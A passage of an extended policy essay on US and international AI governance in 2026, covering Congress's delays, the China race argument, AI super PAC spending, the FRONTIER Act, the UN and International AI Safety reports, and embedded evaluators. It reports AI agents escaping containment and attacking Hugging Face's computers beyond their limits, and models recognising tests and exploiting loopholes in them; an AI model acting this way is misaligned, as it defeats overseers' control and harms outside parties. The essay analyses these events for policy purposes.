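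The government response to the July attack supports the claim better than the quotations do. About three weeks later, the leaders of a House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Neither step could have stopped an attack in progress. The government does have some capacity. The Commerce Department employs AI safety researchers, and in August the administration introduced a security review of advanced models before release. However, the review is voluntary, and The Straits Times reports that its scope remains unclear.

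Governments' lack of capacity is also partly a choice. Congress could hire more experts, but one senior Democrat told Solender that "it would be a waste" for committee staff to spend their time learning about AI when a new committee could do that work. AI now falls under many committees because it affects national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection. A single AI committee might fix this, but according to Lau and colleagues, some of the Democrats who will lead existing committees have lobbied against the idea to protect their own areas of responsibility.

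### The race with China

Johnson gave the best-known argument for delay on 13 September, when he told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". The argument assumes that the country with the most capable AI will have an advantage in weapons, intelligence and trade. Under this argument, American rules would mainly slow American companies and let China catch up. The world would then face the same dangers, but from systems that an authoritarian government controls or fails to control.

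The US military reasons similarly. Its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The American lead also appears small. According to the 2026 Stanford AI Index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 17 points in 2023 to about 3. The United States could lose such a narrow lead during even a short pause.

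The main reply is that a system nobody controls would harm both countries, whichever of them built it. Agents that escape from an American company can attack computers in China as easily as in Texas. Being first is an advantage only if the winner can control what it has built, and skipping safety work makes control less likely. The problem doesn't seem to be only American. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an August *WIRED* report that a leading Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had also escaped containment.

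This reply gives both governments a reason to want an agreement but, as with rival companies, doesn't show that either should slow down alone. The dispute is mainly about whether China would slow down too, and whether either country could check that the other had done so. The practitioners in the survey seem torn on this. Most (61%) wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons and only 10% opposed it, but they rated international coordination lowest among ways of reducing catastrophic risk. More than half (54%) expected AI to make a dangerous escalation between the two countries more likely, and 7% expected the opposite.

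The China argument is also much stronger against some rules than others. The United States could lose its lead if it banned the training of more powerful models. A duty to report serious incidents would take up some of a company's time, but it seems very unlikely that this would let China overtake it. Independent audits fall somewhere in between, because a company might have to delay a model if the auditors found a problem. Someone who takes the race seriously could therefore oppose a ban but still support mandatory reporting.

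The administration's policy on chips raises doubts about how far fear of China explains its caution about safety rules. Advanced AI depends on large numbers of specialised chips, many of them from Nvidia. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Perhaps officials thought the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Still, if the administration was avoiding safety rules to protect its lead over China, one might expect it to have guarded the chips more carefully.

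Many members of Congress want chip restrictions now, and Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, both support adding them to the annual defence bill. The restrictions would not by themselves make any model safer, but they could weaken the case against safety rules, because a country with a longer lead has more time to take precautions before others catch up.

### Votes, money and the calendar

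Politicians who regulate AI may lose support immediately and never get credit for the benefits. If a new rule delays a popular product or lowers share prices, voters and investors notice within weeks. If it prevents a catastrophe, nobody can be sure the catastrophe would have happened. Trump sees AI as an engine of the American stock market, according to the Associated Press, so the immediate downside would be particularly visible to him.

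Elections also determine when Congress has time to act. In September, many Democrats said they would deal with AI in 2027 if they won. They did win, but National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* expects attention to shift quickly to the 2028 presidential election. Because an election is almost always approaching, Congress can keep postponing action on a danger that may arrive within a few years.

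However, voters now seem to reward regulation. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and in a survey in October, 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation. In an exit poll described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question didn't separate the two, and data centres may have mattered more to voters. On the same day, they passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

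Congress has responded faster to the anger about data centres. Johnson found time for a bill on them before the election. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on construction permits that would also protect households from the centres' energy costs. Politicians of both parties can evidently act when an issue raises people's electricity bills. The risk of losing control of AI has no such effect, which supports the idea that political reward, and not just belief, determines what gets done.

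The industry also tries to influence what politicians gain or lose. Huang's success with the chip sales suggests that personal access to a president can matter, although Trump may have wanted the sales for his own reasons. Campaign money is easier to trace. The AI industry's largest spending goes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing, supports light national rules, while Public First supports stricter ones. The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

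| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Backers | Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm; Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Anthropic; Dario Amodei and other AI safety advocates |
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

People connected with AI companies therefore paid for both campaigns, and the side that favours stricter rules spent slightly more. The totals leave out much of what the same people gave elsewhere. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Marc Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. Some of this money went to Leading the Future, so these sums can't simply be added to the totals. Musk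 spent more than $445 million, but he has many interests besides AI.

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races, but many of them held safe seats and would have won anyway, so the win rate is little evidence that its money mattered. Better evidence would come from comparing close races with and without the money, but there were few to compare. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports an analysis by The Intercept, a news site, which found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

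The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who wrote his state's AI safety law, ran for Congress. The two networks spent $21.3 million on the fight over him, 42% of everything they spent in the primaries, according to The Intercept's count. He lost in June, even though Public First spent $15 million to help him, according to NDTV Profit, and Leading the Future spent only $8 million against him. Some accounts still treat the result as a triumph for Leading the Future. Its side suffered a similar defeat in November in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican who lost the Senate race there, UA.News reports.

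Even when a politician acts in line with a donor's views, it can be unclear whether the donation influenced them. Public First spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina, survive a primary in March. In September she signed Beyer's letter calling for AI legislation. The money may have made her more willing to sign, but Public First may also have supported her because she already held such views.

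Super PACs may matter more through fear than through election results. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter rules, says Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate [lawmakers] into not sticking their necks out", according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Win rates can't test this, because they don't show which bills lawmakers were too afraid to introduce. A legislator who dropped a bill after a warning would be better evidence, but Haworth's quoted remarks don't name one. At least some members were not frightened, since ten signed Beyer's letter seven weeks before the election.

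The threat also seems to be weakening. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI super PACs changing tactics, facing a backlash from both parties. In September, Brockman backed out of a planned donation of another $25 million to Leading the Future. The new House will include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, the architects of two of the most sweeping state AI laws. Public First supported both candidates.

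### Which rules to pass

Members of Congress who agree that AI needs rules want very different ones. These were the main federal proposals in the autumn of 2026.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) and four others | Require safety plans, audits and incident reports, and let the government halt a dangerous model |
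| Kill switch bills | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) in the House; John Kennedy (Republican) in the Senate | Require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down |
| Senate bill on catastrophic risks (in negotiation) | John Thune and Ted Cruz (Republicans), Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Require companies to test for catastrophic dangers and report them |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Make developers liable when AI causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person |
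| Pause and ban | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence |

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of these. According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would cover any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They would all have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and tell the government about critical safety incidents, including loss of control. Larger developers would also have to publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for an independent audit every year. The largest would have to give an independent verifier access to their records at any time.

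The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. People can therefore support it without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

The bill would also create the emergency procedure that some practitioners found missing. A verifier that saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days at first, and for 90 days after a formal finding. Fines could reach $10 million per violation per day. But the decision would belong to a member of the president's cabinet, and the bill makes this the only way for the federal government to restrict a model on these grounds. The procedure might therefore never be used under a president who dislikes such restrictions.

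Two common objections to regulation are that it will harm innovation and that it will protect large companies from small ones. Moran, for instance, wants "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent" policy because "we need AI to flourish". The FRONTIER Act partly answers both objections by giving the heaviest duties to the companies that can best afford them. Its strictest rules apply only to developers with revenues above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. A start-up would have no duties under the bill unless it trained a frontier model, and then it would only have to publish and report. This does not answer the objection that even the largest companies should not have to wait for the government's approval during an emergency.

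The hardest dispute is whether federal rules should override state laws. Companies generally prefer one set of rules to fifty. Many Democrats fear that a weak federal law would cancel stronger state ones, and want federal rules to set a minimum. Roll Call (2026) reported that the sponsors' first draft, in June, proposed overriding state laws for three years. They narrowed the override over the following weeks, which persuaded the advocacy group Public Knowledge to support a proposal it had opposed, according to Capitol Releases. The July bill would still stop states from adding their own requirements for audits, incident reports and disclosure of catastrophic risks.

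In November, Trahan was reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws and to require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Strengthening the bill could therefore mean losing the Republican whose support made it bipartisan.

A Democratic AI bill would need Republican votes to become law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster (a minority's power to block a vote), and the Democrats will have 56. If Trump vetoed the bill, two thirds of each chamber would have to vote to override him. With every member voting, that is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Democrats also disagree about what a law should do. Their proposals range from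 safety standards to a federal charter for AI companies like the one that banks need, and Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently.

Disagreement doesn't fully explain why nothing passed in 2026, because some modest ideas already had support from both parties. The House kill switch bill and the FRONTIER Act each had Democratic and Republican sponsors. According to LegiScan, the House sent the FRONTIER Act to committee on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and it was still there when the warnings came in September. The majority's leaders largely decide which bills reach a vote in the House, so a bill with support from both parties can stall if the Speaker has other priorities. The Democrats will set the agenda after January, and it should then become clearer whether the leadership or the disagreement was the greater obstacle.

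On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned and while Congress was still arguing, California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. The state is home to OpenAI and Anthropic and has at least as much to lose as Washington if regulation drives AI companies away. But its governor and legislative majority belong to the same party, it does not have to manage the country's rivalry with China, and OpenAI supported the law. One state cannot show which of these differences mattered most, and rules for auditors are a much smaller step than the power to halt a model. Still, California's law suggests that fear of harming the industry need not stop a government from acting when it has the votes and the largest companies do not resist.

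## How researchers' views reach decision makers

To reach a shared understanding, policymakers and AI researchers have to use words in the same sense, accept the same facts about current systems, know where experts disagree and why, and settle in advance which observations should lead to which actions. They can make good rules together without agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe.

The same phrase can cover very different events. The surveyed national security practitioners' 33% estimate for AI operating outside human control might include a brief escape. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "loss of control" only when nobody controls the systems and there is no clear way to regain control. A minister who applies this stricter definition to the survey's figure will be more frightened than either source justifies.

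It also matters whether experts disagree about facts or about how much risk is worth taking, because new test results can settle only disagreements about facts.

When governments have not agreed in advance on what would trigger action, companies and the public can't predict when they will act. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide, then reversed the order after 18 days. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) points out that both decisions came from executive discretion rather than a process set out in law. A trigger agreed beforehand, such as a model copying itself onto outside servers during a test, would give everyone the same warning.

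### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, and the United Kingdom commissioned Bengio to lead it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the original rules. The chair chooses the writers and has the final say on the report's scope and wording.

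For the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) nominated members of the panel that advises the report's chair. China nominated a member, but the United States, home to most of the leading developers, did not. Some nominees are scientists and others are closer to government. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice lists a university professor for Brazil and the country's chief science adviser for Canada. Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) reported that Ireland nominated an executive at its national research agency, who described himself as a conduit to the country's AI experts. Panel members are also supposed to promote the findings at home, so a government hears about the report from somebody it picked.

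More than 30 people write the text. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes for review to the advisory panel, civil society organisations, a group of senior researchers, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers decide which comments to accept.

If the advisory panel can't agree, the chair decides. Under the 2024 rules, members who still disagreed could have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. Those rules covered only the two versions of the first report, but the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice, updated in July 2025 for the second report, still allows the report to note dissenting views. This right belongs to the panel's nominees, not to writers who disagree with the chair.

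The rules also require the report to explain where the wider expert community disagrees, and the 2026 edition does this on several questions. It says that some economists expect new jobs to make up for those lost to AI, while others think widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. For AI's progress up to 2030, it presents four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. Ministers can plan with these scenarios, which reflect the uncertainty more accurately than a single forecast would.

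The report's best-known idea is the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Policymakers who act early may choose measures that don't work or that do harm, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected. The dilemma is much less serious for a cheap, reversible measure than for a ban, particularly if the measure produces some of the missing evidence.

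The report is affected by the same delay. It used evidence published before December 2025 and concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. In July, five months after it came out, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack doesn't refute the report, because OpenAI could still contain the agents and the report had warned that systems were improving in relevant areas. But a minister who remembered only the conclusion about current systems would have been poorly prepared for the attack.

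The report makes no policy recommendations, which helps people with very different politics work on it together. It therefore can't specify which observation should lead a government to act. It does describe 12 companies' plans for managing risks as their models improve, but the companies wrote those plans themselves and can change them.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI by consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations. The Secretary-General proposed a shortlist and the Assembly appointed 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

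The panel's first product, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out on 1 July. The UN sent it to all 193 member states before their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva the following week. The panel plans shorter briefs on urgent topics, and its next annual report will inform a second dialogue in New York in May 2027.

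The preliminary report warns that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will obey instructions, and no reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. The panel can't yet say whether AI's productivity gains on particular tasks will add up to gains for whole economies, or how much AI helps small groups make biological weapons. It counted more than 40 types of governance instruments for AI, from laws to voluntary codes, and found little evidence about how well they work.

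Ressa told reporters that the world "can no longer say we did not know" (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). The panel's main contribution is that it reaches more countries. Most UN members were not at Bletchley, and the panel's report says most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models themselves.

The General Assembly told the panel to record both scientific agreement and disagreement. But Ressa said the panel required a broad consensus before including a finding, and the report says only that no member is expected to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues object that this plays down the disagreements that governments most need to see. The objection is largely fair. The report does say where forecasts diverge, but not how many of the 40 members doubted the passage on losing control, or why.

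Tucker and colleagues also want to know more about the panel's funding and its members' interests. The panel names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and it publishes no declarations of interests. Tucker and colleagues say these omissions are not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. One of the group, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, so at least one of the critics supports the idea.

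They are less convincing when they say the panel criticises companies for assessing themselves but then relies on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. One of their examples is the estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every few months. That estimate comes from METR, which is an independent evaluator, although it relies on developers for access.

The UN panel's most serious limit is that its founding resolution restricts it to non-military matters. Governments that resist slowing AI development often argue that a rival would gain a military advantage, and the panel can't assess that argument. A president who hears about AI's risks from the UN and about China's progress from his generals gets no advice that weighs one against the other.

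### The climate panel as a model

The obvious model for both bodies is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists write long assessments and whose member governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Approval makes the summary harder to ignore, because a government that has accepted a sentence can't easily call it alarmist later. But it also gives every government a chance to weaken the wording first, which Tucker and colleagues call the panel's sharpest independence problem.

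For AI, the experts who wrote the International AI Safety Report and the members of the UN panel had full discretion over their texts. The findings are therefore more clearly their own, but no government has committed itself to them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise in which a separate advisory council would review the UN panel's annual report and could add footnotes. Governments would then see any objections next to the findings, which would remain in the report.

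Line-by-line approval would also be too slow. Climate assessments appear years apart, which does little harm because the basic physics stays the same. Minkara explains that the UN designed its AI panel to report annually. Even a year is a long time, because the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months and so grows about eightfold between reports.

Climate scientists can also measure temperatures and greenhouse gases without permission from oil companies, while much of the best evidence about frontier AI belongs to the companies that build it. Bengio and colleagues note that these developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. Climate scientists also share a well-tested theory of why the planet warms, whereas AI researchers have no agreed theory of when a system will act against its instructions. A vote by governments can't make up for either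 problem. The climate panel's habits, such as saying how confident its authors are in each finding, are a better model for AI than its approval procedure.

### Institutes that test models for governments

Government AI institutes can give faster and more specific advice. Britain's institute employs technical staff who test frontier models, sometimes before their release, so a minister can ask them about a particular system rather than AI in general. The institute also provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, and the UK government (2025) says it will do so until the report has a long-term international host.

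These advisers depend on both companies and governments. Where no law requires access, companies decide how much to give. They may also insist that results stay confidential, so parliament and the public may never learn what the minister was told. Governments decide what the institutes are for. In 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The research need not change with the name, but staff can tell from the new name which findings their ministers most want to hear.

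The tests are also becoming harder to trust. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often recognise when they are being tested and find loopholes in the tests, so testers might miss a dangerous ability before release. An honest institute would have to tell its minister that a model passed, but that passing means less than it did a year ago. Such caveats tend to disappear as a result moves up through a department, much as MacKenzie's missile figures lost theirs on the way to the programme managers.

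Few governments have such an institute. The United Nations panel describes the institutions needed for independent assessments as "embryonic" and finds that even many advanced economies lack the expertise. Ministers in countries without an institute have to rely on foreign institutes, the two international reports or the companies.

### Hearings, briefings and open letters

The leaders of a US congressional committee choose the witnesses for its hearings and may invite scientists who already agree with them. A witness usually gets five minutes for an opening statement and then answers members' questions, which is a poor way to explain how AI training can go wrong. But hearings are public, so other experts can correct mistakes, and members of both parties can question the same witness.

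A private briefing offers more time and candour but no correction. When ControlAI briefs British parliamentarians, it chooses both the evidence and the request, and a parliamentarian who hears nothing else won't learn how widely researchers' estimates of the risk vary. (Company lobbyists hold private meetings too, and nobody corrects them either.)

Many of the politicians who meet ControlAI later sign its statement, but there is no comparison group to show how many would have signed anyway. ControlAI could get better evidence fairly cheaply by randomly choosing which parliamentarians to approach this year and which to approach next year, then counting the signatures in both groups before approaching the second. Asking signatories six months later what the statement said would show whether they had understood the argument or just agreed to a polite request.

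Open letters reach far more people but carry much less information. The organisers write the text, and people who agree with it sign, though they may have quite different reasons. The shorter the text, the more reasons it can cover. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement is an extreme case. It was one sentence long, so people who would have disagreed about a longer text could sign it.

Such a letter can still be useful in the other channels. ControlAI's statement draws on the 2023 statement, which was therefore used as evidence in briefings three years later. Politicians learned from it that the worry was respectable, but not how many researchers shared it.

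### Whether information changes minds

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard University based on his and Yudkowsky's book. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed the subject for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, and took questions from the audience. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The two men surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

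About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. The surveys used AI Impacts' question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, with the added assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. How much people changed their estimates depended on how much they already knew.

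| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

An hour of argument can evidently change the views of people who are new to the subject. (One participant had never heard of it, which was too few for a separate row in the table.) Many politicians are also new to it, so this is encouraging for anyone who wants to brief them. Field's experiment, in which researchers barely changed their views after reading a short text, tested a much weaker intervention.

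There are good reasons for caution, most of which Kestin and Soares acknowledge. The attendees had chosen to come to a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of respondents already agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction risk before the talk, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The speaker also co-wrote the study, and some attendees may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. The study had no control group, and without a later survey it can't show whether the change lasted.

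The table also shows that newcomers and experts gave similar estimates before the event, but afterwards people who had known less about the subject tended to give higher ones. If the talk had passed on what experts know, the newcomers' estimates should have stayed close to the experts', but the two groups moved apart. This is weak evidence, because only ten people had described themselves as experts and just two of them changed their answer. Still, it suggests that persuading people of a danger may not be the same as helping them understand it.

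Experiments on political persuasion support this distinction. The UN panel reports studies in which AI systems tried to change people's opinions, and false claims were as persuasive as true ones. So if a politician changes her mind after a briefing, that shows the briefing was persuasive, not that it was right. The same applies if a meeting with Nvidia convinces her that there is nothing to worry about.

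A better test would be whether politicians can use what they have learned. After a good briefing, they should be able to distinguish loss of control from misuse, give the best argument against their own view, and name an observation that would change their mind. Politicians who have only learned to be afraid won't be able to do any of this, and will probably be easy to reassure at the next meeting.

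### Whether incidents move governments more than arguments

Many people expect governments to take AI seriously only after something goes wrong, and some evidence supports this. In September 2025, a US Senate subcommittee heard from Megan Garcia, whose teenage son had died by suicide after forming an attachment to a chatbot, and that year senators introduced a bill on age checks for chatbots. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election because of digital interference, the first such decision in Europe, although the legal dispute continues. The UN panel, which cites both cases, says many rules meant to protect elections and rights work better after harm has occurred than before.

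The events of 2026 don't fit this view so neatly. The attack on Hugging Face was the kind of incident that should have moved Congress, but the rush of calls for action came only after Coxon resigned in September. His resignation was an argument, or at least a warning from a man who had given something up to make it, and no new accident accompanied it. (Congress also spends most of August away from Washington, which explains some of the delay.)

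Coxon brought the danger into the news, but might have sounded like one more worried engineer if the attack had not made it believable. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had drafted it before either event, so colleagues who wanted to act already had a bill to support. The bill's content came from arguments developed in work that few people had noticed.

Incidents are also an unreliable way for politicians to learn about AI risk, and they may come too late. They draw attention to harm that has already happened, so a cyberattack by AI agents leads politicians to think about cybersecurity, even if the more worrying fact is that the agents ignored their limits. Researchers can help by saying beforehand what a small incident would mean. If they had told ministers in 2025 that agents attacking outside computers during a test would be a sign of poor control, the July attack would have confirmed their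 prediction. Without a prediction, the company, its critics and the government could each choose an interpretation afterwards.

### Who speaks for researchers

O'Donovan and colleagues complain that "a few powerful voices" dominate the public debate about AI, while the scientists who work on it directly are seldom heard. Among scientists, Bengio is the clearest example of a powerful voice, because he chairs or co-chairs both international assessments, the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report. At least two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are also senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, and the UN panel cites that report when it describes the evidence dilemma. Because the two assessments draw partly on the same people, their agreement is weaker evidence for a minister than agreement between independent groups would be.

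Bengio has, however, included people who disagree with him in the International AI Safety Report. Kapoor, who argues with Narayanan that AI is a normal technology, helped to write it. Narayanan is a senior adviser, as is Hinton, who is much more alarmed about AI. The report also states that current systems can't yet cause a loss of control, which would be surprising if Bengio had used his final say as chair to frighten governments.

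The objection applies more to the choice of topics than to the accuracy of the text. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition left these out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI's capabilities, and referred readers to the UN panel for the broader picture. But Tucker and colleagues find that the UN panel also gives the most prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which matches the research interests of some of its best-known members. The UN report does have chapters on human rights, culture and child safety, but gives them less prominence. Most researchers in the University College London survey named more ordinary worries, and they might not see these priorities as representative of their profession.

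A scientific report need not divide its pages according to a poll, because a danger can deserve study if it is severe and poorly understood, even when few researchers name it as their greatest worry. Bengio and colleagues give this reason for their narrower scope, arguing that the evidence dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is thinnest. The reason is respectable, but ministers should know that the scope was a choice, so that they don't mistake the contents page for a ranking of AI researchers' worries.

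The UN panel says that 88% of leading AI researchers are men. In the University College London survey, women were significantly more likely than men to think that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. Even with a fair chair, a committee of the field's most senior people will tend to miss such differences of opinion.

Tucker and colleagues propose that the UN panel publish how it chooses and ranks its topics, what counts as a consensus, and any minority views. The panel could go further and ask its 40 members to answer the same questions separately, then publish the spread of answers with the main reasons on each side. The experts in the MIT Delphi study worked in a similar way. For example, a minister would learn that 25 members expect a serious loss of control within ten years if nothing changes and 15 don't, and what evidence each group is waiting for.

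## Rules and agreements that would change incentives

The two-company game used earlier to explain the race also shows how much a government must change a company's incentives to stop it from racing.

### A penalty for racing

If each company would lose C = 20 in a catastrophe, both race. Suppose a government now charges a penalty, F, to any company that races.

| Its rival | The company races | The company paces | Pacing is better if |
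|---|---|---|---|
| Paces | 8 − F | 4.6 | F is above 3.4 |
| Races | 1 − F | −2 | F is above 3 |

A penalty above 3.4 therefore makes pacing the better choice whatever the rival does. Both companies then pace, so neither is penalized, and each gets 4.6 instead of 1. A company could sincerely ask for a rule that would punish it for racing, as long as the rule also punished its rival.

The penalty has to be large, since 3.4 is about a third of the 10 that a company gains by leading alone. It also has to be certain, because a smaller fine that is always imposed can deter racing more than a much larger one that rarely is. If the government catches and punishes racing only half the time, F must exceed 6.8. If it does so one time in ten, F must exceed 34, which is more than three times the gain from leading alone and perhaps more than the company could pay.

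If all the gains double, the penalty has to exceed 8.4 rather than 3.4, so a fixed sum can soon become too small in a growing industry. Companies' beliefs about the damage from a catastrophe also matter more once there is a penalty. Persuading both companies that they would lose 40 rather than 20 would not by itself stop them racing, but it would cut the penalty needed from 3.4 to 1.8.

In the game, racing is a single act that everyone can see. No law defines racing, so real rules have to punish things an inspector can observe, such as a skipped test or a missing report. Fines reduce the reward for racing, and liability makes a company pay for more of the harm it causes. Evaluators and incident reports provide the information needed to impose penalties and can also help rivals trust each other.

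### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such late testing could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside a company long before it is released, and much of the risk depends on how the company monitors it. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can examine training, records and procedures.

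Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give METR the kind of access an employee has, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, fits this standard poorly. The two companies already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

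OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November. The details in the table come from the assessors' announcements and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run |
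| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception and manipulation | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

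OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, without revealing the information itself.

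Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can, in many cases, approve each member of the research teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as credible, voluntary work by OpenAI, but he thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

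Even with full access, a small team can't read everything. The three outside researchers who investigated the July attack at OpenAI had two days on site at first and six in total. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Evaluators who depend on AI to check other AI systems may therefore miss the most important failures.

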